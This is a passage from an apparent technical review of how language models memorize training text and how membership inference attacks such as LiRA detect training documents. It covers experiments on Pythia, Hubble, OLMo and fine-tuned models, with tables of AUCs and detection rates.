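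The calculation has other limitations. At each checkpoint, Eichin and colleagues inserted each passage into a batch of other text and calculated the update it would have produced, rather than following the passage's real occurrences in training. Pythia's developers didn't release the optimizer's internal state, so the researchers left out momentum and estimated how the optimizer would have scaled the update. They also couldn't reproduce extraction for 10% to 20% of the passages that Biderman and colleagues had recorded as memorized. Small numerical differences in hardware and software are probably the reason, since a single changed token can reverse the result for a borderline passage.

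To check their explanation, they tried to predict from a single checkpoint which of the 128 passages the finished model would reproduce. At step 10,000, a simple classifier that used only the loss was right for 84.4% of the passages. Adding sensitivity, update size and the alignments raised this to 90.6%, or eight more passages. Half of the sample was memorized, but the share in a real corpus is far smaller, so the same classifier would produce many more false positives there.

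They also found that setting about 0.002% of the parameters outside the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) to zero stopped the 1-billion-parameter model from reproducing almost any of the memorized passages, with little effect on its loss on the controls. Disabling just one attention head, a component that draws on earlier tokens, left only six of the 64 memorized passages extractable. In models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, they found no single head with this effect. This suggests that smaller models use the same components to reproduce many passages, so the result doesn't show that the removed parameters store a particular document.

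Eichin and colleagues write that their results contradict the finding by Tirumala and colleagues that larger models memorize faster. The disagreement may come from the measure or the sample, since Tirumala and colleagues counted correct tokens across the training data, while Eichin and colleagues followed a few passages that each finished model could recite. Both groups found that larger models forget less. In the larger Pythia models, other training data and weight decay did less to overwrite recited passages, and in the largest ones weight decay slightly helped preserve them on average.

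### Inserting text at random

Researchers can use Pythia to identify which passages a model memorized, but not always why, because a passage with many copies may also be simple, and either property could explain the memorization. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separate these explanations by inserting texts into the training data and choosing at random how often each one appears. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination, they trained one standard model and one whose data also contained the inserted texts, which included book passages, biographies, chats and test questions.

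They assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times and placed each copy between ordinary documents. Some smaller sets of texts used only a few of these levels. They first removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the texts, to keep the counts accurate. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. The texts that appeared zero times serve as non-members from the same source.

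For the same number of copies of a text, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion on nearly every measure. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. The experiment used only two corpus sizes, so it can't show that memorization depends on this ratio alone. A larger corpus also puts more training steps between copies. A text with 16 copies appears about once every 3,000 steps in the shorter run and once every 15,000 steps in the longer one, so five times as many updates can overwrite it before the next copy.

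The 8-billion-parameter models memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter ones at the same number of copies, and their memorization was measurable with fewer copies. In a smaller comparison at a fixed 1 billion parameters, a model with more layers memorized slightly more than one with fewer, wider layers.

The number of copies needed also depends on how memorization is measured. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies were enough for a significant difference in loss, but word-for-word extraction (generating 100 tokens from the previous 50) didn't show a difference until there were 16. Between those levels, a document can have a clear effect on loss that extraction tests would not detect.

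### When the copies appear

In 2025, Xiong and colleagues listed the effect of data order on memorization as an open question. Wei and colleagues tested it by training six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with all the inserted texts confined to one half or one quarter of the run. When the copies appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization on their tests. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than the model whose copies were spread over the whole run. In intermediate checkpoints, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while the model was training on the copies, peaked when they stopped and then declined.

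Spacing can't explain the difference between the first and last quarters, because a text with 256 copies appears about once every 47 steps in both. The learning rate can't easily explain it either. In the middle of the last quarter, it was only about a seventh of what it had been in the middle of the first, which should have made each copy's effect smaller. The late copies had the advantage that few updates followed them, and those updates were small.

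This result also suggests why position seemed not to matter in Pythia. If copies of a memorized passage are scattered throughout the data, the position of any one copy is a poor guide to when the model last trained on the passage. Wei and colleagues controlled all the copies, so the first-quarter model did not train on the text again for the rest of the run.

Wei and colleagues recommend that developers place sensitive data early in training and use a larger corpus to dilute it. They showed the effect of order only in 1-billion-parameter models, and larger models may forget less. For an investigator, this order effect makes a failed extraction particularly weak evidence about documents from early in training.

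Another experiment by Wei and colleagues shows that learning facts can differ from memorizing wording. They trained models on many different paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. When an attacker knew everything else in the biography, exact copies made it easier to pick out the missing detail from a list. Accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter model was 100% after training on exact copies and 89% after training on paraphrases. But when the attacker knew only the person's name, paraphrases made the detail easier to pick out for biographies repeated many times. Paraphrasing didn't always help models learn the content, though. After training on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the models' accuracy on the original questions was no better than chance.

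### How the number of copies affects detection

Wei and colleagues also used the inserted texts to test membership inference. The simplest attack they tried uses only the model's loss on a text, without a reference model. For the models trained on 500 billion tokens, its AUC was:

| Copies | Book passages, 8B | Book passages, 1B | Biographies, 8B | Biographies, 1B | MMLU questions, 8B | MMLU questions, 1B |
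|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The attack separates members from non-members almost perfectly in both models with 256 copies, but with 16 copies the result depends heavily on model size and the type of text. The book passages, which came from rarely downloaded books, were harder to detect than the biographies and test questions at every copy count from 4 to 16.

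This attack can barely detect a text that appeared only once in training, and even the small advantage in the table may be partly due to chance. The standard 8-billion-parameter model never trained on any of these texts, yet the attack had an AUC of 0.52 on the book passages assigned to appear once, compared with 0.54 for the model that did train on them. The AUCs for the untrained and trained models were 0.49 and 0.54 on the biographies, and 0.51 and 0.53 on the MMLU questions.

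A stronger attack, Min-K%++, focuses on the tokens the model predicts least well. It raised the AUC to between 0.55 and 0.58 for a single copy in the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 0.86 to 0.94 for 16 copies of an MMLU question. At 256 copies, its AUC of 0.95 to 0.99 was slightly lower than that of the loss alone.

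## How well training examples can be detected as epochs, data and model size change

Wei and colleagues' attacks could barely detect a text that appeared once in training. These attacks used only the trained model, so they may have missed a trace that a stronger attack would detect. One stronger attack compares the model with many others, some trained on the text and some not. Researchers have now run it on language models that differ in size, amount of training data and number of epochs.

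### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

The plain loss test labels an example a member of the training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, so it can mislabel easy examples as members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested this on an image classifier trained on 25,000 small photos. On an even mix of members and non-members, the test was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photos with the lowest losses, where the test should be most reliable, only 48% were members, which is no better than chance. None of the 1% with the highest losses were members, so a high loss was good evidence that a photo wasn't in the training data.

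Carlini and colleagues' alternative, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, compares the model's loss on an example with the losses that are normal for that same example. For a text, it works like this:

1. Train many reference models in the same way as the target model, each on a random half of a large pool of texts. About half of them will have trained on any given text. (Reference models usually exclude the text, but LiRA uses both kinds.)
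2. Compute every reference model's loss on the text. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the losses of those that didn't.
3. Compute the target model's loss on the text, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that loss by the height of the "without" curve.

score = p(loss | trained with the text) / p(loss | trained without it)

Suppose the models that trained on the chemistry worksheet have an average loss of 2.30 nats per token on it, the others average 2.40, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the target model's loss is 2.32, the score is about 3.3, so this loss is about 3.3 times as likely for a model that trained on the worksheet as for one that didn't. If the worksheet had a 50% chance of being in the training data before we measured the loss, the probability is now 77%. If only 1 in 100 candidate documents is in the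 training data, the probability is about 3%.

Training conditions determine how far apart the curves are. If one pass over a huge corpus lowers the average loss on the worksheet only from 2.40 to 2.38, the same target loss of 2.32 gives a score of about 1.8. Random variation between training runs widens both curves, making them harder to tell apart.

### Tests that detected dates instead of membership

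LiRA can require a hundred or more reference models, which takes more compute than most researchers who study large language models have. Many used attacks that need less compute, and several groups reported AUCs of around 0.8 on pretrained models. To measure success, they needed non-members, meaning text the model was not trained on. Developers rarely set aside a random sample of their web data, so researchers usually collected text written after the model's training data ended.

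The popular benchmark WikiMIA uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events after the start of 2023 as non-members. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, classified these pages without querying any language model. They labeled a page a member if the latest date in its text was before 2023. This caught 52.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. A simple classifier based on which words appear in the text caught 94.7%.

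Das and colleagues did the same for seven other benchmarks and beat the best published result on every one, by margins that ranged from a fraction of a point to many points. Narrowing the difference in dates didn't fully solve the problem. In a benchmark that compared scientific papers from February and March 2023, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase tied to a conference deadline that month. Because the same scores are possible without a model, the published scores aren't evidence that the attacks detect training data, although the attacks may have used some information from the models.

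Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested how well attacks work when members and non-members date from the same period. They ran five of the less compute-intensive attacks on Pythia models, with members and non-members from the training and test portions of the same corpus. The AUC was below 0.6 for every type of text except code from GitHub. On Wikipedia articles, the best attack on the 12-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.579. The same attack on the same model had an AUC of 0.796 when the researchers replaced the non-members with articles written from August 2023 onward.

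Newer articles are easier to separate from the training data partly because they share less wording with it. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the original non-members also appeared in the training data, compared with 13.9% for the newer articles. Duan and colleagues produced the same effect without changing the dates by keeping only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less, which raised the AUC of the plain loss test on medical papers from 0.506 to 0.780. An investigator who compared the chemistry worksheet with newer or more unusual documents could therefore get a convincing result that had nothing to do with membership.

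Researchers still use these benchmarks for closed models because there are few alternatives. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI models to continue a text and measured how much of the real continuation the models reproduced. They used WikiMIA and similar datasets and acknowledged the problem with dates, which makes it unclear how much of their measured success reflects membership.

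### Model size and the amount of data

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by training over 4,000 models of their own, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. For each experiment, they took a pool of texts twice as large as the training set and trained each model on a random half, so members and non-members differed only by chance. They then ran LiRA, usually with 128 reference models.

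In the main experiment, every model made one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. The results were:

| Parameters (millions) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 44 | 0.620 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 0.683 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

All of these AUCs are better than guessing, so a single pass leaves a trace that a strong attack can detect. But none reaches 0.7, and more reference models would probably not help much, because doubling their number from 128 to 256 raised the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model by only 0.2%.

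Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal results because the data grew in proportion to the model. The capacity formula in *How much do language models memorize?* would also predict this. Hayes and colleagues suggest that small differences between runs may matter, or that another rule for choosing the amount of data might give steadier results, but they tested neither idea. The sharp drop between 302 and 489 million parameters remains unexplained, and the low figure at 1 billion doesn't show that larger models are generally harder to attack.

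When they instead trained every model on the same number of texts, about 8.3 million, larger models were consistently easier to attack. Duan and colleagues saw a similar trend in the Pythia models, which all trained on the same data. A larger model has more capacity for each text unless its corpus grows in proportion.

Detection also depended on the amount of data when model size was fixed. Hayes and colleagues trained 140-million-parameter models for one epoch on between 50,000 and 10 million texts. The AUC was highest, at 0.753, with about a million texts, and fell below 0.7 at both extremes. With 128 texts per batch, the smallest dataset provided only about 390 training steps, so the model had probably not learned enough to leave a clear trace. Duan and colleagues found the same rise and fall within single Pythia runs. Their attacks on recently seen text started near chance, improved over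 the first few thousand steps and then gradually got worse as the model saw more data.

### More epochs and the learning rate

Training for a second epoch affected detection much more clearly than changing the model size. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for one epoch on 2.2 million texts, and another for two epochs on half as many. Both models processed the same total number of tokens, but the AUC was 0.620 for the first and 0.744 for the second. Halfway through the two-epoch run, when the model had seen each text once, the AUC was 0.628. This suggests that the second epoch, rather than the smaller dataset, caused most of the increase.

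In a longer experiment, a 140-million-parameter model made ten passes over 7 million texts, and the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first epoch to 0.797 after the last. With only about 524,000 texts, the rise was much faster:

| Epochs | AUC with 524,000 texts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.604 |
| 2 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.944 |
| 13 or more | close to 1 |

In *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, Gomez (2026) derives a related bound for CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions. For attacks based on how closely the model matches an image with its caption, the expected difference between members and non-members is at most proportional to the number of epochs divided by the number of training examples. In Gomez's experiments, enlarging the dataset with everything else fixed lowered the AUC of one such attack from 0.94 to 0.51. The bound doesn't directly apply to language models,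 but it fits the pattern that Hayes and colleagues found, in which repeating the data makes members easier to detect and adding new data usually makes them harder.

However, a higher AUC doesn't always make it easier to show that a particular text was in the training data. In both experiments where Hayes and colleagues tracked a multi-epoch run on a full token budget, more training raised LiRA's AUC but made its most confident identifications less reliable. It caught fewer members at very low false-positive rates after later epochs than after earlier ones. Hayes and colleagues don't explain why.

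A checkpoint from a long run can differ from the final model of a short run, even after the same number of epochs. In the ten-epoch experiment, the AUC was 0.573 after one epoch, but a model of the same size trained for only one epoch on the same number of texts had an AUC of 0.678. Hayes and colleagues believe the learning rate caused the difference. In their standard schedule, the rate rises to 0.0003 and then falls along a cosine curve to 0.00003 by the end of training. If that curve covers ten epochs instead of one, the rate after the first epoch is still about 0.00029, almost ten times the rate at the end of the short run.

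A high learning rate lets new batches overwrite more of what the model learned from earlier texts. It probably also makes the loss on any one text vary more between models, which would widen both of LiRA's curves. The short run ended with many small updates that did less of this. Comparing the two finished runs is therefore a better way to estimate the effect of nine additional epochs. The AUC rises from 0.678 to 0.797, about half the increase measured within the ten-epoch run. The shape of the learning rate's decline seems to matter much less, since linear and cosine schedules gave AUCs of 0.676 and 0.675 in one-epoch runs.

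### Which texts are detectable

Even when the average result is stable, the result for a single text can change from one training run to the next. Hayes and colleagues repeated the attack on 64 target models for each text. On average, LiRA correctly classified a member 54.3% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points between target models. Texts used late in training were easier to detect than those used early, as in the experiments on forgetting. Longer texts and texts with more unusual words also tended to be easier to detect.

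*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel et al., 2026) found similar instability in classifiers trained on images and purchase records. At extremely low false-positive rates, the set of examples that LiRA flagged changed considerably between runs, although the overall ranking was more stable. LiRA's success was also strongly related to the ratio of test loss to training loss, so the generalization gap is useful for a quick check of the average risk.

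They also criticize the usual practice of testing attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members. Hayes and colleagues' results show how much the proportion of members matters. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for a 140-million-parameter model after one epoch, 713 were members. Half of the candidates were members, so a text with a score this high was about 2.5 times as likely to come from the training data as from outside it. If only 1% of candidates had been members, a text with a score this high would have had about a 2.5% chance of being one.

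### Detection without extraction

Hayes and colleagues then checked whether the model could reproduce the 713 members that LiRA had identified. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50 exactly. The most easily extracted member had a probability of about one in 100,000, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting it.

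These results are compatible because LiRA can detect a text whose loss is unusually low compared with its loss under models that never saw it, while extraction requires the loss itself to be close to zero. Suppose training lowers the loss on a 50-token passage from 3.0 to 2.9 nats per token. The passage becomes about 150 times as likely, which could be a clear sign of membership if its loss varies little across those other models. But its probability is still about one in 10⁶³, so the model will never generate it in practice.

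Conversely, a model can recite the widely copied pool-chemical safety notice even though LiRA couldn't tell whether any one copy was in the data, because its two curves for that copy would almost coincide.

Detection and extraction are therefore different tests, not stronger and weaker versions of the same one. LiRA may find evidence that the worksheet was in the training data even if the model can't reproduce it, so a positive result doesn't show that the model stores the worksheet's wording. The two tests are more likely to agree after heavy repetition, as they did in Wei and colleagues' models. Hayes and colleagues tested extraction only on a small model after a single epoch, where there is much less memorization of either kind.

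### Fine-tuned models

Detection is much easier when the text was in the fine-tuning data. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to smaller datasets and repeated passes. It also helps that the model has usually had little or no further training that could overwrite the examples, and that the attacker can often use the original pretrained model as a reference model instead of training one.

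Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned all the weights of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for two epochs on medical conversations, medical instructions or news summaries. Even the plain loss test, which was near chance on most pretraining data, had AUCs of 0.77, 0.91 and 0.93. Their attack gives the model related text first and measures how much this improves its prediction. Predictions improve less for members, because the model has already learned most of what the extra text could provide. This attack raised the AUCs to between 0.94 and 0.97. A classifier that used only the words in each text scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which is good evidence that differences between the member and non-member texts don't explain these results.

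For the medical conversations, Lu and colleagues' attack had an AUC of 0.94 but detected only 17% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If the bromide worksheet had been in a fine-tuning set like this one, the attack would probably have missed it at that threshold.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, found more members by looking only at tokens that the fine-tuned model gets wrong. When a model already predicts a token well, training has little left to change. When it predicts a token badly, training on the text pushes the probability of the correct token up, often without making it the model's top choice. Their attack adds up the increases in log-probability at these tokens compared with the pretrained model, and divides them by the decreases:

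score = total increase / total decrease

One membership inference attack was tested on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) after up to three epochs of fine-tuning on 10,000 Wikipedia passages. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 66.3% of members (passages used in training), compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method. At 0.1%, it caught 14.0%. The tested checkpoint had the lowest loss on separate validation text, so this wasn't simply the result of training past the point where the model generalized best.

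A single epoch can be enough to make many training examples detectable. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on news articles, the attack detected 54.1% of the training examples after one epoch and 90.2% after three, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The gap between training and test loss also grew over those epochs. Three checkpoints are too few to establish how closely the detection rate and this gap are related, but the results are consistent with repeated passes increasing both.

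The method of fine-tuning can matter even more than the number of epochs. Ilić and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with training only small LoRA adapters. On the same collection of news articles, their attack caught the following shares of members at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 82.6% | 1.5% |
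| GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 99.0% | 17.6% |

With LoRA, larger models were much easier to attack. The researchers tried only one LoRA configuration, and Lu and colleagues found that larger adapters generally made detection easier. The type of text also matters. When Ilić and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2 on a different dataset, made up of short news items, their attack detected 46.7% of the training examples.

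## What a single exposure leaves behind in a real training run

Hayes and colleagues needed more than a hundred reference models to detect texts after a single pass, and could still only estimate what any one text had added. A more direct approach is to train the same model twice, with and without certain documents, and compare the results. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) does this with a real training stage, using the developer's published run as one of the two.

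### Repeating an official run with different documents

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) pretrained its open model OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 50 billion in a mid-training stage. AI2 published the data and the random seed that determines its order. Banaei and colleagues started from the checkpoint at the end of pretraining and repeated the mid-training stage with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced about 0.2% of the text chunks with their own documents. AI2's run therefore shows what the model would have been like without those documents.

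The researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. The two documents in a pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the pretrained model to predict. The researchers added one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, to the training data. The main results use the 4,832 pairs in which the chosen document appeared only once and neither document shared a passage of 40 or more words with OLMo's earlier training data.

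For each document, the researchers calculated a gain:

gain = log-likelihood per token under the new model − log-likelihood per token under AI2's model

The effect of training on a document is then its gain minus its partner's. If an inserted paper gains 0.050 nats per token and its partner gains 0.028, the effect is 0.022. The subtraction is necessary because the new model also trained on thousands of other inserted documents, which can change its predictions for both papers.

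The experiment covers one small model and one stage of its training, because repeating pretraining would have cost too much. Detection was also somewhat easier than usual, because every inserted document began at the start of a 4,096-token training window and the researchers scored it with the same boundaries. Ordinary documents can begin anywhere in a window.

### A clear average effect, but few identifiable documents

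A single exposure raised the log-likelihood of a document by 0.0221 nats per token on average, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. If training on a document made no difference, the share would be about half. This is very strong evidence that one exposure leaves a trace, though a small one. The exposure makes a typical token about 2% more likely and a 50-token passage about three times as likely.

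An investigator with a single suspicious document usually has no matched partner for it, so must compare its gain with the gains of other documents. That comparison gave an AUC of 0.767. With one threshold for all document types, the test detected only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

As with LiRA, a positive result means much less when few of the candidates are members. Suppose the investigator tests 100,000 documents, of which 0.2%, or 200, were in the training data. The test flags 3.8% of those 200, which is about 8 documents. It also flags 1% of the other 99,800, which is 998. The share of flagged documents that are members is therefore:

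7.6 / (7.6 + 998) ≈ 0.8%

Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged documents were in the training data. That share would rise to 17% if 5% of the candidates were members, and to 79% if half were.

AI2's run is already about as close to a perfect reference model as anyone could get, so a better reference would not solve this problem. Gains vary too much between documents. Among documents that neither model had trained on, the standard deviation of the gain was 0.0286, which is larger than the average effect of membership. Two AI2 runs that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of 0.0075, so ordinary variation between runs explains little of the spread. Most of it probably comes from the other inserted documents, which improved the model's predictions for some texts much more than for others.

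Scoring more of a document helps only up to a point. For arXiv papers, the AUC rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096, but scoring the rest of each paper added almost nothing. Scoring more text measures a document's gain more precisely, but it doesn't reveal how much of that gain came from other documents.

Short, formulaic documents were much easier to identify. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the test caught 52.0% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers, although the average effects were similar (0.0251 and 0.0232). The posts' gains varied less, which made an effect of similar size easier to detect. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its random error raised the overall share caught from 16.5% to 31.4%. Even so, if only 0.2% of candidate posts were in the training data, a test that caught 52% of those would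 be correct for only about 9% of the posts it flagged.

### Why 13 pairs are enough to test a collection

The same small effect becomes easy to detect when the question is whether a whole collection was in the training data. The effect varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.0309, but that variation partly cancels out in an average. For n pairs, the standard error of the average is:

standard error = 0.0309 / √n

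For 13 pairs, the standard error is 0.0086. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm classifies the collection as part of the data if the average difference is above 0.0141, which is 1.645 standard errors above zero. The expected difference, 0.0221, is 0.93 standard errors above that threshold, so the test succeeds about 82% of the time. With 12 pairs, it would succeed just under 80% of the time, so 13 is the smallest number that meets the usual 80% standard. When Banaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 13 real pairs at random, the test succeeded in 81% of the draws.

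A 5% chance of a false alarm is a lenient standard for accusing a developer of using someone's data. By the same calculation, lowering it to 1% would require 20 pairs, which is still few compared with the thousands of articles a publisher might own.

Nobody outside the experiment would have such a good reference model, so the researchers also tried two more realistic ones. One was another official AI2 run, which used the same mid-training data in a different random order. The other was the publicly available checkpoint from the end of pretraining.

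| Reference model | AUC for one document | Members caught at 1% false positives | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same run without the documents | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Retrained with another seed | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Published checkpoint | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |

The retrained model was almost as useful as the exact counterfactual, but it had trained on AI2's exact data mixture, which an outsider could rarely reproduce for a closed model. The checkpoint was much less useful because it had not gone through mid-training, so comparing against it also captured everything else the model learned in that stage. Without a reference model, the loss had an AUC of 0.519, and the best other score reached only 0.566.

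The test also needs suitable non-members. In the experiment, a coin flip guaranteed that inserted documents and their partners were comparable. A publisher would have to find articles similar to the suspected ones that it knows the developer didn't use, such as articles it never put online. Even then, a positive result would be evidence about the collection as a whole and wouldn't show which articles were in the data.

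### How similar documents can imitate membership

The results for arXiv papers show most clearly why comparable non-members are needed. Papers that neither model had trained on gained 0.0421 nats per token, and training on a particular paper added another 0.0232. An inserted paper therefore gained about 0.065 in total, nearly two-thirds of which it would have gained even if the researchers had left it out.

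The likely cause is that arXiv papers made up 90% of the inserted tokens. Training on thousands of papers made the new model better at predicting papers in general. Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts that neither model had trained on gained less (0.0107 and 0.0066). The amount of inserted text can't fully explain this, because the smaller groups' gains didn't follow their share of the tokens. Small differences in hardware and software between the two runs may also have contributed.

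This spillover can produce convincing but false evidence. Banaei and colleagues tested collections of 13 arXiv papers that were not in the training data, using StackExchange posts as the non-members. The test wrongly identified them as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A larger collection would not help, because averaging reduces random variation but not a systematic difference between two types of text.

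Suppose the investigator in the bromide case compares the developer's model with an older one that trained on very little chemistry. The newer model will probably assign the chemistry worksheet a higher probability even if it never trained on that worksheet, because it trained on others. To establish that the worksheet was in the training data, the investigator would have to show that its probability rose more between the two models than the probability of similar worksheets that were not in the data.

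Spillover also matters for causal claims, because training on a large set of related documents can change the model's predictions for a text more than training on the text itself.

### How the trace fades, and why the final model hides it

To follow the effect over time, Banaei and colleagues scored every document at 24 checkpoints, about one for every 1,000 training steps. At the last checkpoint before a document's insertion, there was almost no difference between it and its partner. The difference jumped at the next checkpoint and then declined:

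| Steps since the document | Further training data | Share of the peak effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 2–4 billion tokens | 68% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 8–13 billion tokens | 39% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 25–34 billion tokens | 19% |

Later updates overwrote most of what the new model had learned from the document. AI2's model was not simply catching up, since both models trained on nearly the same data after the insertion. The true losses are probably larger than those in the table, because the first checkpoint came about 500 steps after the insertion on average, when some of the effect had already faded.

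In the final model, documents from early in the stage had left about as strong a trace as documents from near the end. Someone who examined only that model would conclude instead that it had forgotten nothing.

The learning rate explains the contradiction. It falls linearly to zero during OLMo's mid-training, and is at 92% of its starting value at step 2,000 and 8% at step 22,000. An early document therefore causes a large update, most of which later training undoes, while a late document causes a small update that mostly remains. Documents inserted before step 4,000 had a peak effect of 0.0843 nats per token, of which 21% remained at the end. For documents inserted after step 20,000, the peak was 0.0217 and 82% remained. Multiplying the peak by the fraction that remained gives a final effect of about 0.018 nats per token for both groups.

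The two tendencies don't fully cancel. The average final effect was 0.0221, so documents from the middle of the stage must have ended with a stronger trace than those from either end. Over the first 90% of the stage, the final effect rose by about 0.008, roughly a third of the average. Banaei and colleagues call this flat to slightly increasing, which is fair given that the peaks differed fourfold. They caution that a different learning-rate schedule would produce a different pattern.

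For the same reason, these figures are a poor guide to documents from pretraining. A document from early in OLMo's pretraining is followed by about 80 times as much data as one from the start of mid-training, and it comes at a different point in the learning-rate schedule. The experiment gives no estimate of how much of the earlier document's effect would remain.

### Why other studies find late examples easier to detect

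Lu and colleagues separated recency from the learning rate in a fine-tuning experiment. They divided the training data into ten parts, trained on the parts in a fixed order and measured how well their attack detected examples from each. With a constant learning rate, later parts were clearly easier to detect. With a learning rate that rose and then fell along a cosine curve, detection kept improving for a while after the rate peaked, but dropped sharply for the last parts, when the updates had become too small to leave much trace. They also shuffled the order of the parts and concluded that the contents of the parts didn't cause these patterns.

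This resembles the pattern in OLMo's mid-training, where examples from the middle of the stage left the strongest trace in the final model. It suggests that late examples are easier to detect only if the learning rate is still high enough when the model trains on them. That would fit two other results. Hayes and colleagues found late texts easier to detect with a schedule that ended at a tenth of its maximum learning rate instead of at zero. Wei and colleagues found that their models best memorized text from the last quarter of training, when the learning rate was low but not yet close to zero. Confirming the explanation would require runs that differ only in how far the learning rate falls.

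Late data can also be easier to detect because of what it contains. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using data from pretraining, mid-training and post-training. It matched non-members to members by source and vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best attacks had an average AUC of only 0.68. For the more effective attacks, the average was 0.58 on pretraining data, 0.75 on mid-training data and 0.65 on post-training data. These differences look like an effect of the training stage.

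Most of the difference came from math problems in purpose-built datasets, which AI2 used only in the two later stages. These problems had an average AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.59 for everything else. When Shi and colleagues left them out, the averages for the three stages were 0.57, 0.61 and 0.55. Repetition doesn't seem to explain why the math problems were easier to detect. The web pages in the test appeared about nine times each in the training data and had an AUC of 0.62, while one set of math problems appeared 1.25 times on average and had an AUC of 0.90.

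If documents seen late in training are easy to detect, an investigator should check whether they also differ in kind from earlier ones, since that could make them easier to detect. Such a difference can't explain the results of Hayes and colleagues, whose models trained on randomly ordered web text throughout.

### What more copies add

Banaei and colleagues also inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times. The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies:

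| Copies | Effect (nats per token) | Effect per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.328 | 0.021 |
| 32 | 0.726 | 0.023 |

With 32 copies, a typical token became about twice as likely. The growth must slow eventually, because the loss can't fall below zero, but there was no sign of that yet. Spacing made little difference in this stage. Four copies within 1% of the run had an effect of 0.076, compared with 0.080 for four copies spread throughout.

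At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test caught 6% of papers with one copy, 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These percentages are rough because each level above one copy had only about 100 pairs, so one or two unusual non-members could change the threshold. Even with eight copies, if only 0.2% of the papers tested were members, only 13% of flagged papers would be members.

An extra exposure to a text the model has already been trained on can be easier to detect than a first exposure to a new one. The researchers inserted Wikipedia pages that had already appeared in both of OLMo's training stages. One more exposure had a slightly smaller effect than a first exposure to a new page (0.0164 versus 0.0182), but the AUC was higher (0.957 versus 0.874). This result shows that the extra exposure is detectable, but it can't separate pages that were in the original data from pages that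 were not.

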